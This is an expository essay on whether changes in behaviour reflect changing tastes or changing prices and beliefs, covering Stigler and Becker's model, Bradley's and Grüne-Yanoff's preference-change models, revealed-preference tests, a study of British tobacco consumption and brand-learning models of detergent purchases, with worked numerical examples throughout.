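Suppose a listener has 12 free hours a week. Each hour of music produces S units of appreciation (M), each hour of anything else produces one unit of Z, and her utility is √M + √Z. In the first year S is 1, and her best choice is six hours of music. The practice raises S to 2. In the second year her best choice is eight hours, which gives M = 16, Z = 4 and a utility of 6, compared with about 5.91 if she stayed at six hours. To get a unit of appreciation, she used to give up an hour of other things, and now she gives up half an hour. Economists call this a shadow price because she gives up time rather than money. She listens more because the shadow price of appreciation has fallen.

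This listener doesn't look ahead. Stigler and Becker assume that people do, so their shadow price has a second term:

shadow price = (value of an hour) / (appreciation gained from one more hour) − A,

where A is the value of the listening time that today's appreciation will save later. Suppose that skill in the second year is 1 + M/6, where M is the first year's appreciation, and that the listener cares equally about both years. She will then listen for about 9.5 hours a week in the first year, partly as an investment, and 8.6 hours in the second. Her hours fall, but her appreciation rises from 9.5 units to about 22, and its shadow price falls from 0.52 of an hour to 0.39. The model therefore doesn't imply that people spend more and more time on whatever they are learning to enjoy. According to Stigler and Becker, the hours are more likely to rise if demand for appreciation is elastic, meaning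 that people respond strongly to its price.

An observer who knew only the first listener's hours could explain the increase by a change in taste. The utility she gets from t hours of music is √S × √t, so doubling her skill multiplies it by √2, or about 1.41. Someone whose skill never changed but who came to care 1.41 times as much about music would also go from six hours to eight. The observer can infer only the product of skill and taste from the hours, just as one could infer only the product of probability and utility from the diner's choices. Skill also isn't a belief, since the listener may have known from the start how much she would enjoy Bach after a year's practice.

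### Heroin and necklaces

The commodity that heroin produces is euphoria, and today's euphoria reduces the stock of what the paper calls euphoric capital, so the next dose produces less. Suppose a user gets 10 units of euphoria from 10 doses, and tolerance then halves the euphoria from each dose, which doubles the shadow price of euphoria. If the user cuts back to 8 units, they will need 16 doses, but if they cut back to 4 units, they will need only 8. Heroin use therefore grows only if demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that people cut back little when its shadow price rises. Stigler and Becker conclude that inelastic demand makes heroin addictive, which reverses the usual view that addiction makes demand inelastic.

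Advertising was a harder case, because the economist John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that its whole purpose was to create desires. Stigler and Becker thought that advertising changed how much of a commodity people believe they get from a product. If a $100 necklace seems to bring 10 units of social prestige, prestige costs $10 a unit. If an advertisement persuades the buyer that the necklace brings 20 units, this change in belief lowers the price to $5 a unit, even if the advertisement is false. A fall in what the paper calls "price" can therefore reflect either the listener's real gain in skill or the buyer's mistake.

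### Whether anything could refute it

Stigler and Becker wrote that nobody could prove directly that tastes are constant, and asked readers to judge the thesis by whether it produced more useful results than its rival. They listed things it couldn't yet explain, including inflation, and said they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. They complained that economists mostly appealed to changing tastes when their analysis had broken down. They called their own hypothesis "trivial", since it only requires economists to apply ordinary economic logic as widely as they can.

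A rule like this can't be false, but it may explain nothing. Jacobs (2016) argues in *Accounting for Changing Tastes* that anyone can reconcile any sequence of choices with stable preferences by making the preferences complicated enough. When behaviour changes, the economist finds something else that changed at the same time and adds it to the utility function. If nothing observable changed, the economist can assume that something unobservable did, and Jacobs gives the human capital in Stigler and Becker's model as a prime example. Jacobs concludes that, strictly speaking, whether preferences are stable is "a matter of definition". In a 1973 paper with Robert Michael, Becker had made the same complaint about models with changing tastes, arguing that without a theory of how tastes form, they could explain any observation and we would learn nothing from them.

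Stigler and Becker answered that tastes can vary in endless ways, while prices and incomes have to obey the rest of economic theory. If the price of appreciation falls, for example, people should consume more of it. They also insisted that their account of advertising did more than change the language, because it made a new prediction. A firm in a perfectly competitive market gains nothing by advertising in the standard theory, but it can gain in theirs. The gain is larger when the market for the commodity is more competitive, provided that competition doesn't make it harder for firms to set their products apart.

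This answer depends on the evidence about the price. If the listener goes from six hours to eight, an economist can infer that her skill doubled, and if she goes from six to four, that it halved. Neither inference can be shown wrong if nobody has measured her skill. But a music teacher could measure it, and if a year of listening had left her no better at following a fugue, the economist would have to find another price that had changed or give up the explanation.

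Heroin allows a stricter test, because economists can estimate the elasticity of demand from how much users cut back when the price rises. If doctors find that tolerance is building up and users respond strongly to price, the model predicts that use will shrink with exposure, so growing use would contradict it. Even then, as Jacobs points out, we couldn't be sure that tastes had changed, because every test of stable preferences assumes that people choose rationally. Evidence can therefore contradict a particular model with fixed tastes, but not the general advice to look for such models.

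### Bradley's three models

Decision theorists ask whether changes of belief can explain every change of preference. In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, the philosopher Richard Bradley compares a model in which only a person's information changes, a second in which prior beliefs can change too, and a third in which basic desires can also change. He builds on Richard Jeffrey's theory, in which any statement can have both a probability and a desirability, which measures how welcome it would be to learn that the statement is true.

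In the classical model, someone who learns for certain that a statement is true adopts the preferences they already had on the supposition that it was. Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, describes a guest choosing wine to take to a dinner party. Suppose white wine is worth 10 with fish and 3 with meat, while red is worth 4 with fish and 8 with meat. If the guest thinks the chance of fish is 0.4, white scores 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8 and red scores 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.4, so the guest plans to take red. When the hosts say they are serving fish, the guest, who already preferred white with fish, switches to white.

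People also change their minds without learning anything for certain, perhaps because of a glimpse of something or a half-memory. Jeffrey conditioning divides the possibilities into separate cases, A₁, A₂ and so on, and lets their probabilities shift from p to q. The probability of any other statement B, given each case, stays the same:

q(B) = Σ p(B | Aᵢ) · q(Aᵢ).

In another of Bradley's examples, a friend sometimes serves lunch outdoors, and a guest with hay fever hopes to eat inside. Suppose eating outside is worth 10 to the guest if there is little pollen and 0 if there is a lot, and eating inside is worth 5 either way. If the guest puts the chance of low pollen at 0.3, eating outside has an expected value of 3, so the guest prefers to eat inside. If the air then seems clearer than expected and the guest raises that chance to 0.7, the expected value rises to 7 and the guest prefers to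 eat outside, although the values of 10, 0 and 5 haven't changed.

The classical model can't reproduce this, because the guest never became certain that there was little pollen. One could add a statement the guest is certain of, such as "the air looked clear to me at noon". But the guest would then need a prior opinion about how likely low pollen was given exactly that impression, and few people have such opinions. In the classical model, further conditioning also never lowers a probability that has reached 1, whereas a guest who has moved only from 0.3 to 0.7 can later decide that the light was deceptive and move back.

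Generalised conditioning lets the desirability of the cases change as well. If v stands for the old desirabilities and w for the new ones, the new desirability of any statement X is

w(X) = Σ [ v(X and Aᵢ) + w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ) ] · q(Aᵢ | X).

When beliefs stay the same, this reduces to

w(X) = v(X) + Σ [ w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ) ] · p(Aᵢ | X),

so X gains from each case in proportion to how likely that case is if X is true. Suppose a craving makes a spicy dinner 5 points more desirable to someone and leaves a mild one as it was. One restaurant has a desirability of 6 and a 0.2 chance of serving something spicy, and another has a desirability of 4 and a 0.8 chance. The first rises by 1 to 7, the second rises by 4 to 8, and the diner's preference between them reverses.

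Under either of the other models, a spicy dinner can become more desirable relative to a mild one only if the diner learns something about what such dinners are like. Changing the probabilities of two cases doesn't change how desirable they are relative to each other. Bradley illustrates this with a lecturer who would much rather teach advanced decision theory than introductory logic. Hearing which course the head of department is likely to assign shouldn't change how strong that preference is. If the lecturer's description of each outcome already includes everything that matters, there is nothing left to learn about it, so neither model can account for a change in the ranking of such outcomes.

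Becker's thesis requires fixed tastes to explain all behaviour, so one change of that kind would disprove it. But a defender can always explain an apparent change by describing the outcomes in more detail. For example, the person who grew tired of one brand of mustard may always have preferred whichever brand they hadn't eaten lately, in which case only their recent meals have changed. Strohmaier and Messerli endorse Franz Dietrich and Christian List's objection that such descriptions require a person to have beliefs and preferences about many more things. The economist can then keep tastes fixed only by assuming an implausibly complicated mind.

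Generalised conditioning is also hard to refute. Grüne-Yanoff (2011) reports in *Preference change and conservatism* that Bradley showed that, for any two states of mind, generalised conditioning on some set of cases leads from one to the other. It can therefore describe every change of preference. Sufficiently complicated stable tastes can too, so this ability is not evidence for either account.

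### One reversal among three restaurants

Grüne-Yanoff complains that Bradley's model leaves out an important part of how preferences change. In his example, a diner prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, and then comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. The diner could now rank them Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan; or Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi; or Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan. Generalised conditioning doesn't help the diner choose between these rankings, because it works out the consequences only once each cuisine has its new desirability. Grüne-Yanoff finds this unrealistic, because people often start with a single reversed comparison and have to work out the rest.

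He prefers a model by Sven Ove Hansson, adapted from a logic for revising beliefs, in which the diner changes as few comparisons as possible. This rules out the last of the three rankings, which reverses all three of the diner's original comparisons, while each of the others reverses only two. Grüne-Yanoff defends this conservatism partly by arguing that changing preferences takes effort and that people need some stability to carry out their plans. He also calls preferences a kind of accumulated capital, because they preserve reasoning that a person may have forgotten. In Stigler and Becker's model, by contrast, the capital is skill at satisfying a taste that never changes.

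Grüne-Yanoff tried to repair Bradley's model by adding measures of how far a new ranking is from the old one. One measure, which Bradley suggested to him, adds up the changes in desirability. In this example, all three rankings are equally close to the original by that measure. Another measure counts the options whose desirability changes. With four restaurants, moving the favourite to last place counts as one change, although it reverses three comparisons. Grüne-Yanoff adds that some diners have no preference between Afghan and Chinese food even though they rank each against Bangladeshi. These diners have less to give up when they change their minds, but Bradley's model can't represent a missing preference.

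Grüne-Yanoff concedes that his comparison puts Bradley's model at a disadvantage, since Bradley designed it for people who have more information about their desires. Hansson's model leaves out how strongly the diner wants each meal and how this depends on beliefs. It also has trouble when the diner has a special reason for a larger change in preferences. For example, if the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef, someone who stops liking one may reasonably stop liking both.

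Bradley's earlier paper suggests the reply that rules of conditioning are tools for what Jeffrey called the art of judgement, and needn't settle every case. The missing information may also be easy to get. If the diner has simply come to like Chinese food more, it moves to the top and the other two keep their order. If Afghan food has lost its appeal, it drops to the bottom.

Grüne-Yanoff stipulates that the diner's beliefs play no part in the reversal. But the diner changes preference after sampling both menus, which is how people find out what a restaurant's food is like, so Becker could have explained the reversal as learning.

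### Where the line falls

Strohmaier and Messerli (2024) treat preferences as mental states that cause choices. They call a preference fundamental if no other preference, together with the person's beliefs, grounds or justifies it. A fundamental preference change occurs when at least one fundamental preference changes, appears or disappears. No longer wanting a plate of sushi after learning that the fish is old doesn't qualify.

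On this definition, a change can be fundamental even if information caused it. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine an outgoing person who receives a letter about the death of a loved one and loses all interest in social events. The letter changes what the person wants, rather than revealing that parties are a worse way of getting something they still want. Bradley makes a similar allowance by limiting his models to the rational effects of learning, so they needn't apply to someone who discovers a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it.

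Strohmaier and Messerli think that fundamental changes in preferences do happen, and they cite heroin as a counterexample to Stigler and Becker. Heroin interferes with the nervous system, so if preferences are states of the nervous system, it would be surprising if the drug left them all unchanged. This argument is plausible but not decisive, because tolerance is also a state of the nervous system, and a drug could alter the euphoria from each dose without altering how much the user values euphoria. Growing up is a better example. It is hard to believe that a six-year-old values romance as much as an adult does and merely lacks the skill to produce it, though one could describe puberty that way, as a fall in the shadow price of romance.

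People with the same preferences can respond differently to the same news, and this is the best reason to think that the line between taste and belief is a fact about the person. Strohmaier and Messerli describe some people who want to do good because they want to obey God, and others who want to obey God because they want to do good. Both groups believe that God commands what is good, so they may make all the same choices. If they came to believe that God had commanded something cruel, the first group would have a reason to do it and the second would have a reason to stop obeying. The groups differ in this way even if they never come to believe that.

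Whether tastes have changed is arguably a choice of description, because someone has to decide what counts as an outcome. If the outcome is an hour of Bach, the listener has come to value it more, but if it is appreciation, she values it as much as before and has become better at producing it. Sometimes a description with fixed tastes is obviously better. Jacobs mentions a consumer who wants winter boots in January and ice cream in July, and hardly anyone would explain that by a change in basic tastes.

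Both views are partly right. The analyst chooses the outcomes, but once they are chosen, whether a change came from taste or belief is a fact about the person. If the outcomes are meals, telling a diner that a favourable review was fake should reverse a change of belief but not a craving. This test can mislead, because the grieving person might start enjoying parties again if the letter turned out to be a mistake.

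Facts about the person can also count against a choice of outcomes. Suppose someone offered the listener a pill that produced all her musical appreciation without any music. If appreciation is what she values, she should take the pill and spend her eight hours on something else. If she would refuse because she wants to hear the music, appreciation was the wrong outcome to choose, and her growing attachment to Bach may be a change of taste.

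## Tobacco consumption, prices and tastes

Stigler and Becker advised economists to explain new behaviour by changes in prices or incomes. Statisticians record both for ordinary goods, so economists can check whether these changes are enough to explain a household's purchases. They use revealed preference, the method of inferring people's preferences from what they buy at given prices. It can show that no fixed ranking of goods fits the purchases, but not why the ranking changed.

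### Purchases that contradict each other

Suppose a household spends £10 a week on tobacco and other goods. In the first year tobacco costs £2 a pack and other goods cost £1 a unit, and the household buys 4 packs and 2 units. In the second year tobacco costs £1 and other goods cost £2, and it buys 2 packs and 4 units.

At the first year's prices, the second bundle would have cost 2 × 2 + 4 × 1 = £8. The household could have bought it with £2 to spare, so it must have preferred the first bundle. At the second year's prices, the first bundle would have cost 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = £8. The household could have afforded it but chose the second bundle, so no single preference ranking can explain both choices.

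In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat showed how to run this check on any finite list of purchases. Let uₜ be the utility of the bundle bought in year t, and let λₜ be the marginal utility of money, the value to the household of one more pound that year. If each extra pound is worth a little less than the one before, a bundle that costs £2 less than the chosen one must be worse by at least 2λₜ. For every pair of years s and t, then,

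uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of bundle s at year t's prices − cost of bundle t at year t's prices).

In the example, this gives u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −2λ₁ − 2λ₂, which is impossible if money is worth anything. Afriat proved that if some set of numbers satisfies all the inequalities, a stable, well-behaved utility function explains every purchase. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to use such tests, recover preferences and forecast demand without assuming a particular formula for utility.

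Carelessness could also produce a contradiction. If the household's tastes never changed, then in one of the two years it spent £10 when £8 would have bought something at least as good, so it wasted at least a fifth of its money. That is a lot to waste through carelessness, but real violations are often much smaller. In *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, Varian (1990) measured the size of violations for 38 consumers and found behaviour very close to optimal. A tiny violation is poor evidence that tastes have changed, because slight carelessness could also explain it.

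The test also misses many changes in tastes. With two goods, data from two years can contradict fixed tastes only if tobacco purchases and tobacco's relative price move in the same direction. In the example, tobacco became cheaper and the household bought less of it. If tobacco had become more expensive, fixed tastes could have explained any fall in smoking, however large. Rising incomes also hide contradictions, because a household that can afford far more than last year reveals little about its tastes by buying something different.

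### Changing tastes that look constant

Some changes in taste can't be detected from demand. *A Note on the Recoverability and Uniqueness of Changing Tastes* (Donaldson and Selden, 1981) considers someone who divides their wealth over three periods. Suppose the person has £1,000 and plans to spend 40% in the first year, 30% in the second and 30% in the third. After they spend the first £400, their tastes change, and they now want to spend three quarters of the remaining £600 in the second year. An observer sees spending of £400, £450 and £150.

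Someone whose tastes never changed, and whose utility from consuming c₁, c₂ and c₃ in the three years was always

c₁^0.40 × c₂^0.45 × c₃^0.15,

would spend exactly the same amounts. The match holds at every level of prices and wealth, because both people always devote the same shares of their money to each year. The observer also can't tell whether the first person saw the change coming. In this example, someone who foresees it still spends 40% in the first year.

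The person before the change and the person after it can be treated as two people who share an income. The first gets 40% and the second gets 60%, whatever the prices. The economist John Chipman had proved that when income shares are fixed, and each person would increase all their purchases in proportion if they became richer, the group's total demand looks like the demand of one person with one utility function. Donaldson and Selden extend the result to any number of periods.

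They conclude that demand behaviour can neither confirm nor refute the general hypothesis that tastes change, unless economists substantially restrict the preferences they allow. Their theorem shows that consistent purchases don't prove constant tastes, but it covers only preferences that keep the spending shares fixed, so other changes of taste may be detectable from purchases. Asking each person at the start how much they planned to spend in the second year would have exposed the change, since the first would have said £300 and the second £450.

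The tobacco household's purchases contradict fixed tastes, and so provide a counterexample, only if we assume that one utility function applies to each year separately. Donaldson and Selden's fixed utility function treats consumption in different years as different goods. If we allow that for tobacco, the household may have wanted all along to smoke more in the first year and less in the second, and the contradiction disappears. Economists usually rule out such preferences, and the tobacco study does too.

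### The smallest change that fits

Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, asked how much of the fall in British smoking between 1980 and 2000 was due to higher prices and how much to changing tastes. They write a household's utility in year t as

v(q) + αₜ × (quantity of tobacco),

where v is a utility function over all goods, q, that never changes. The taste term αₜ raises or lowers the marginal utility of tobacco, meaning the value of a little more of it. A household with this utility behaves exactly like one with fixed tastes v that faces a "virtual" tobacco price of

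actual price − αₜ/λₜ.

The ratio αₜ/λₜ, which they call the taste wedge, is the change in what the household would pay for a little more tobacco. If it is negative, the change in taste works like a tax. (Stigler and Becker could have read the whole study as the history of a shadow price.)

In the two-year example, suppose that λ is 1 in both years, and that α is 0 in the first year and −2 in the second. The virtual price of tobacco in the second year is then £3 instead of £1. At that price, the first year's bundle would cost £16 and the second year's £14. The household therefore no longer passes up a cheaper bundle that it prefers, which removes the contradiction.

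Changes in the taste for tobacco alone can nearly always explain the data. Adams and colleagues prove that they can explain any set of purchases in which the quantity of tobacco differs every year. The virtual price of tobacco can be set so high that a bundle with more tobacco always costs more than a bundle with less. Each bundle is then shown to be preferred only to bundles with less tobacco, so these preferences cannot form a cycle. The theorem applies to any good whose quantity keeps changing, so changing tastes for milk could explain the same data equally well. Adams and colleagues chose tobacco because of outside evidence that people had learned about its dangers.

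Some change in taste will always fit, so Adams and colleagues look for the smallest. They use a computer to find the values of u, λ and α that satisfy the inequalities and minimise the sum of the squared α's. They report α/λ because the size of α has no clear meaning by itself, though the wedges they report are not necessarily the smallest changes in willingness to pay that would fit. In the two-year example, if λ is 0.5 in the second year, an α of −1.5 is enough. That is a smaller shift in utility than −2, but it lowers what the household would pay for a pack by £3 instead of £2. Minimising the change in willingness to pay would give a drop of only a little over £1.

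### Six groups of British households

The purchase data come from the Family Expenditure Survey, which covers about 7,000 randomly selected British households each year. Adams and colleagues used every second year from 1980 to 2000, partly to reduce the influence of habit. They followed people aged 25 to 35 in 1980, since fewer than 5% of smokers start after 25, and divided them by whether they had stayed at school beyond the minimum leaving age of 15. They grouped all purchases into tobacco and other non-durable goods.

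The survey samples different households each time, so Adams and colleagues could not follow the same people's purchases over time. Instead, they estimated tobacco's share of spending at the 55th, 65th and 75th percentiles within each education group, and called these light, moderate and heavy smokers. This method works if changes in taste and price never alter how people rank within a group. That is a strong assumption, because some heavy smokers quit and others don't. If half of them quit, the 75th percentile in 2000 mainly reflects those who kept smoking.

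Many households buy no tobacco, and a household that would buy none at £3 a pack looks the same as one that would buy none even at £1. The statistical model therefore gives each household an underlying tobacco share that can fall below zero, and treats the recorded share as zero whenever it does. Because rising incomes can move budgets too far apart for contradictions to show up, Adams and colleagues estimated what each group would buy if its budget were just large enough, at the new prices, to buy the bundle estimated for the previous survey year.

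The estimated shares of spending on tobacco were:

| | Less educated, 1980 | Less educated, 2000 | More educated, 1980 | More educated, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light smokers | 6.7% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Moderate smokers | 8.3% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Heavy smokers | 10.7% | 9.4% | 7.1% | 2.5% |

Over the same period the relative price of tobacco rose considerably, apart from a pause in the late 1980s. Adams and colleagues found that rising prices could not explain the fall in smoking in any of the six groups without some variation in taste. Tastes moved further away from tobacco among the more educated. The difference between education groups was statistically significant for light and moderate smokers but not for heavy smokers. For less educated heavy smokers, the taste wedge was not significantly different from zero in several years.

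The first of these findings is less straightforward than it sounds, because in a two-good comparison, buying less of a good whose relative price has risen never contradicts fixed tastes. The evidence for taste variation must therefore come from years in which a group's purchases moved in the same direction as the relative price, or from comparisons between groups. Purchases and the relative price may have risen together between 1984 and 1986, when less educated heavy smokers' estimated spending on tobacco rose by about 28%. Unless the price rose as much, they bought more tobacco. But that would suggest a growing taste for tobacco, or reflect the estimates' wide margins of error.

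Comparisons between groups affect the results because the method gives all six groups the same v and measures every taste relative to that of less educated heavy smokers in 1980. Light smokers can therefore have a large negative wedge because they always cared less for tobacco. The change in a group's wedge over time is better evidence of changing tastes than its level.

Adams and colleagues conclude that education had little to do with how heavy smokers' tastes evolved, and suggest that genes may explain why these tastes are so stable. The shares in the table make that stability doubtful for the more educated heavy smokers, who cut their share by almost two thirds, against about an eighth for the less educated. A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be large. The heavy smokers in the two groups also differed from the start, since in 1980 a more educated "heavy smoker"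 spent about the same share on tobacco as a less educated "light smoker".

People often use tobacco and alcohol together, so Adams and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for light and heavy drinkers, leaving out light smokers. Less educated groups again typically showed less change, but the difference was significant only for moderate smokers who drank little. Among heavy smokers who drank heavily, willingness to pay for tobacco hardly changed at either level of education.

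### Tastes or knowledge about health

The study separates the effects of prices and total spending from all other effects, which it calls taste. Unlike models of consumers who learn about products, its model has no term for beliefs. But British smokers were learning a lot about how smoking affected their health in these years, and this would change α just as a loss of pleasure in smoking would.

Suppose a smoker gets £5 worth of pleasure from a pack. She thinks each pack carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a heart attack, which is as bad for her as losing £100,000. The expected harm is £1, so she will pay up to £4. If she learns the chance is really 3 in 100,000, the expected harm rises to £3 and she will pay only £2. With her original beliefs, she would also pay only £2 if the pleasure fell to £3, or if she came to dread a heart attack three times as much. Her purchases and her taste wedge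 would be the same in all three cases.

Adams and colleagues cite surveys from 1984 and 1996 that asked people whether smoking causes heart disease. The proportion who thought so rose from 45.2% to 83.3% among the more educated and from 39.8% to 72.4% among the less educated. The gap in awareness between the two groups therefore widened, as did the gap in their tastes. The exact figures are doubtful, because the paper also puts the proportion for the whole 1984 sample at 25.8%, lower than for either group. Adams and colleagues think the pattern suggests a link between information and taste, but leave a formal test to later work.

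In this report's terms, at least part of their "taste change" was probably a change of belief. The surveys can't show how much, because the respondents were not the people whose purchases Adams and colleagues analysed. Smokers who already knew the risks may have cut down for other reasons, such as new rules about where they could smoke or friends who had given up.

Price changes can also come with information. Rees-Jones and Rozema (2023), in *Price Isn't Everything*, point out that when legislators raise a tax meant to discourage smoking, they usually have to argue that people should smoke less, and interested parties add their own information. An economist who compares sales before and after such a tax may attribute to the price a fall in sales that the publicity caused. Adams and colleagues' method would instead include any effect of the publicity in the taste term.

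To separate taste from belief, researchers would need to ask the same households repeatedly how risky they think smoking is, while recording what they buy. They could also give a random half of the smokers accurate information about the risks and compare how much the two halves would then pay for a pack. Even this wouldn't be conclusive, because a frightening leaflet might change smokers' tastes as well as their beliefs, by making cigarettes disgusting to them.

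A more direct test is to ask smokers what they would pay for a pack of cigarettes they knew to be harmless. A smoker who had only learned about the risk, or had only come to fear heart attacks more, would still pay £5, while one who had lost some of the pleasure of smoking would pay £3. Asking how risky they think smoking is would then separate those who had learned about the risk from those who had come to fear heart attacks more. However, harmless cigarettes don't exist, so the answers about price would be hypothetical.

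### New tastes in every period

Surveys that follow the same people over time allow other tests. *It's complicated* (2026) compares single people with couples in three household panels, including a Dutch one with about 8,000 members, and finds evidence against stable preferences in all three. In *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior*, Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues (2023) instead allow everyone to draw a new utility function in every period and ask whether any behaviour could still contradict the model.

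One person's history of choices can never contradict the model, because each choice might reflect that day's tastes. But the model does restrict what a population can do if different people face different sequences of prices. People's tastes can differ in any way, and a person's tastes in one period can depend on their tastes in another. The model's main assumption is that the distribution of tastes doesn't depend on the options people face.

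Suppose a large number of households have £10 to spend in each of two years, with the two sets of prices from the earlier example. A random half face expensive tobacco first and cheap tobacco second, and the other half face the reverse order. Suppose 30% of the first half buy more tobacco than other goods when tobacco is expensive, and then more other goods than tobacco when it is cheap. Each of these households makes contradictory choices, like the household in the example.

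Tastes that made a household favour tobacco at the high price would also have made it favour tobacco at the low price. Likewise, tastes that favoured other goods when tobacco was cheap would have favoured them when it was expensive. So if the first half had faced the prices in the reverse order, the same 30% would have bought mainly tobacco when it was cheap and mainly other goods when it was expensive. Because the order was assigned at random, at least 30% of the second half should do this. If only 20% do, the model is wrong. Kashaev and colleagues call the general version of this condition D-monotonicity. It limits how common contradictions can be, whereas Afriat's test allows none.

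A further condition, stability, requires that choices in one period don't depend on which options people had in another. Stability fails if households that had cheap tobacco in the first year smoke more in the second than other households with the same prices and budgets. The model therefore allows tastes to change freely but excludes effects of past options, such as addiction that starts because cigarettes were cheap, or learning that depends on which products people could afford to try.

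Kashaev and colleagues applied their test to an online experiment with 2,135 people. One lottery gave equal chances of 0 and 50 tokens, another gave equal chances of 10 and 30, and a third gave a quarter chance of each of these four prizes. Everyone chose once from each of the three possible pairs, in random order. About 8% chose the first lottery over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first, or the reverse. No fixed ranking can explain such choices, so fixed tastes without error can't explain the whole population. The test did not reject the model with changing tastes (p = 0.72).

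The model in which tastes change freely failed the test when Kashaev and colleagues also required every utility function to obey expected utility theory (p < 0.001). Under that theory, the third lottery must rank between the other two because it is an even mixture of them. In any given round, the share of people who prefer the first lottery to the second should then equal the share who prefer the first to the third. The test can therefore reject a model in which tastes change freely, provided the model sufficiently restricts which tastes are possible.

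The success of the more general model is weak evidence that anyone's tastes changed. Suppose everybody has a fixed ranking of the lotteries and picks the wrong one with probability e, independently each time. The chance of choosing in a circle is then e × (1 − e), which equals 8% when e is about 0.09. Such a population would also satisfy the model with changing tastes, because each mistake can be interpreted as a taste that lasted for one choice. Kashaev and colleagues accept this reading and suggest that people may have misjudged the value of the lotteries, perhaps because they were tired or still learning.

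## Brand choice in household purchase records

Adams and colleagues had to compare different households from year to year, but supermarkets can follow the same household for years if its members show a card at the checkout. These records show that people tend to buy the brand they bought last. In the late 1980s in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, liquid Cheer made up about 6% of liquid detergent purchases, according to Osborne (2011), in *Consumer learning, switching costs, and heterogeneity*. But households that had just bought it for at least the second time bought it again on their next purchase 38% of the time.

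There are several possible explanations. These households may always have liked Cheer more than their neighbours did. They may have tried it and learned that it suits their clothes, which is a change of belief. They may find it a nuisance to compare brands again, which economists call a switching cost. Or using Cheer may have made them fonder of it, which is a change of taste.

Using a product can also build skill, as in Stigler and Becker's account of music. Huang (2015), in *Learning by Doing and Consumer Switching Costs*, measured this for digital cameras from the quality of people's pictures. Photographers who switch brands lose an estimated 10% of their skill, a loss they would pay $40 to avoid. Detergent takes little practice to use, so skill probably matters much less there.

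### Lasting differences and the effect of past purchases

People who have been unemployed are more likely than others to be unemployed again. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguished two reasons for patterns like this. Unemployment may itself make it harder to find or keep a job, which is true dependence on the past. Or some people may always have been more likely to lose their jobs, in ways the researcher can't observe. The dependence is then spurious, because past unemployment only helps to identify these people. (Chen and Risen's criticism of the free-choice experiment has the same logic, since a choice can reflect a liking without causing it.)

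Imagine two towns with 1,000 households each, all choosing between Tide (T) and some other brand (O) on three occasions. In the first town, half the households buy Tide 80% of the time and half buy it 20% of the time, and no purchase affects the next one. In the second town, all households are alike. They start with either brand at random, and after that they repeat their last choice 68% of the time. The expected numbers of households that start with Tide are:

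| Three purchases | Lasting differences | Effect of the last purchase |
|---|---|---|
| T, T, T | 260 | 231 |
| T, T, O | 80 | 109 |
| T, O, T | 80 | 51 |
| T, O, O | 80 | 109 |

In both towns, 340 of the 500 households that start with Tide (68%) buy it again the second time. Two purchases per household therefore can't separate the explanations, however many households there are, but three can. If households differ but past purchases have no effect, the order of purchases doesn't matter, so T, T, O is as common as T, O, T. If each purchase makes a repeat more likely, T, O, T is rarer because it takes two switches instead of one.

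This comparison assumes that nothing else changes between purchases. If each household's liking for Tide drifted slowly for unrelated reasons, purchases of the same brand would also tend to come in runs. Osborne, following an argument by the econometrician Gary Chamberlain, explains that past prices provide better evidence. A sale on Tide leads some households to buy it who otherwise wouldn't. If past purchases have no effect, these households will return to their usual choices once the sale ends, so if they keep buying more Tide than before, the purchase must have changed something.

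An earlier purchase could have changed a household's beliefs, its tastes or the trouble of switching brands. All three are forms of true dependence, so researchers need a model of each to tell them apart.

### How a household learns about a brand

Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane published the most influential model of learning about brands in 1996, and Ching, Erdem and Keane (2013), in *Learning Models*, describe it in detail. Each brand has a quality that never changes. A household doesn't know this quality, but has a belief about it in the form of a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean m and variance v. Each use gives the household an experience x, which equals the true quality plus random noise with variance s. A detergent might, for example, remove some stains better than others. The household combines its belief with the experience by Bayes' rule:

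new mean = (m/v + x/s) / (1/v + 1/s)

new variance = 1 / (1/v + 1/s).

Suppose a household expects a new detergent to be worth 5, with a variance of 4, and the noise in each wash also has a variance of 4. The first wash is worth 9. The new mean is (5/4 + 9/4) / (1/4 + 1/4) = 7, and the variance falls to 2. The second wash is worth 4. The mean becomes (7/2 + 4/4) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 6, and the variance falls to about 1.33. The first wash counted for half of the new estimate, the second for a third, and a third wash would count for a quarter.

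In Erdem and Keane's model, quality is the same for everyone, and households disagree about it only because they have had different experiences. Later models often replace quality with a match value, which is how well the brand suits a particular household. Suppose match values for a new brand vary between households as the belief above implies, with a mean of 5 and a variance of 4. Every household also has an old brand that it knows is worth exactly 5. All households try the new brand once, perhaps because of a coupon, and from then on buy whichever brand they expect to like more. Half go back to the old brand after the first use. Of those who stay, about 17% leave after the second use, and about 8% of the rest leave after the third. Switching falls because each experience changes the estimate less than the one before, and because the households that remain mostly have estimates well above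 5.

Learning can also make people loyal to a brand without any habit. Suppose a household dislikes risk and subtracts 0.5 from a brand's expected value for each unit of variance. An untried brand with a mean of 6 and a variance of 4 then scores 6 − 2 = 4, so the household prefers a familiar brand that is certain to be worth 5. (This ignores the noise in each wash, which would lower both scores equally.) A household that plans ahead also has a reason to try the new brand, because what it learns may improve its later choices. Ching and colleagues point out that researchers can't tell how strong these two motives are from raw purchase patterns without first assuming a model.

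In this model, the timing of past uses makes no difference. If the bad wash had come before the good one, the household's estimate would still have ended at 6. With habits, recent purchases normally count for more. Erdem and Keane found that their model fitted detergent purchases better than a standard measure of loyalty that gives recent purchases more weight. This is evidence against a habit that fades, but it doesn't rule out a fondness that grows with each use and never fades, because that could depend only on the number of uses, whatever their timing.

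### Three new detergents in Sioux Falls

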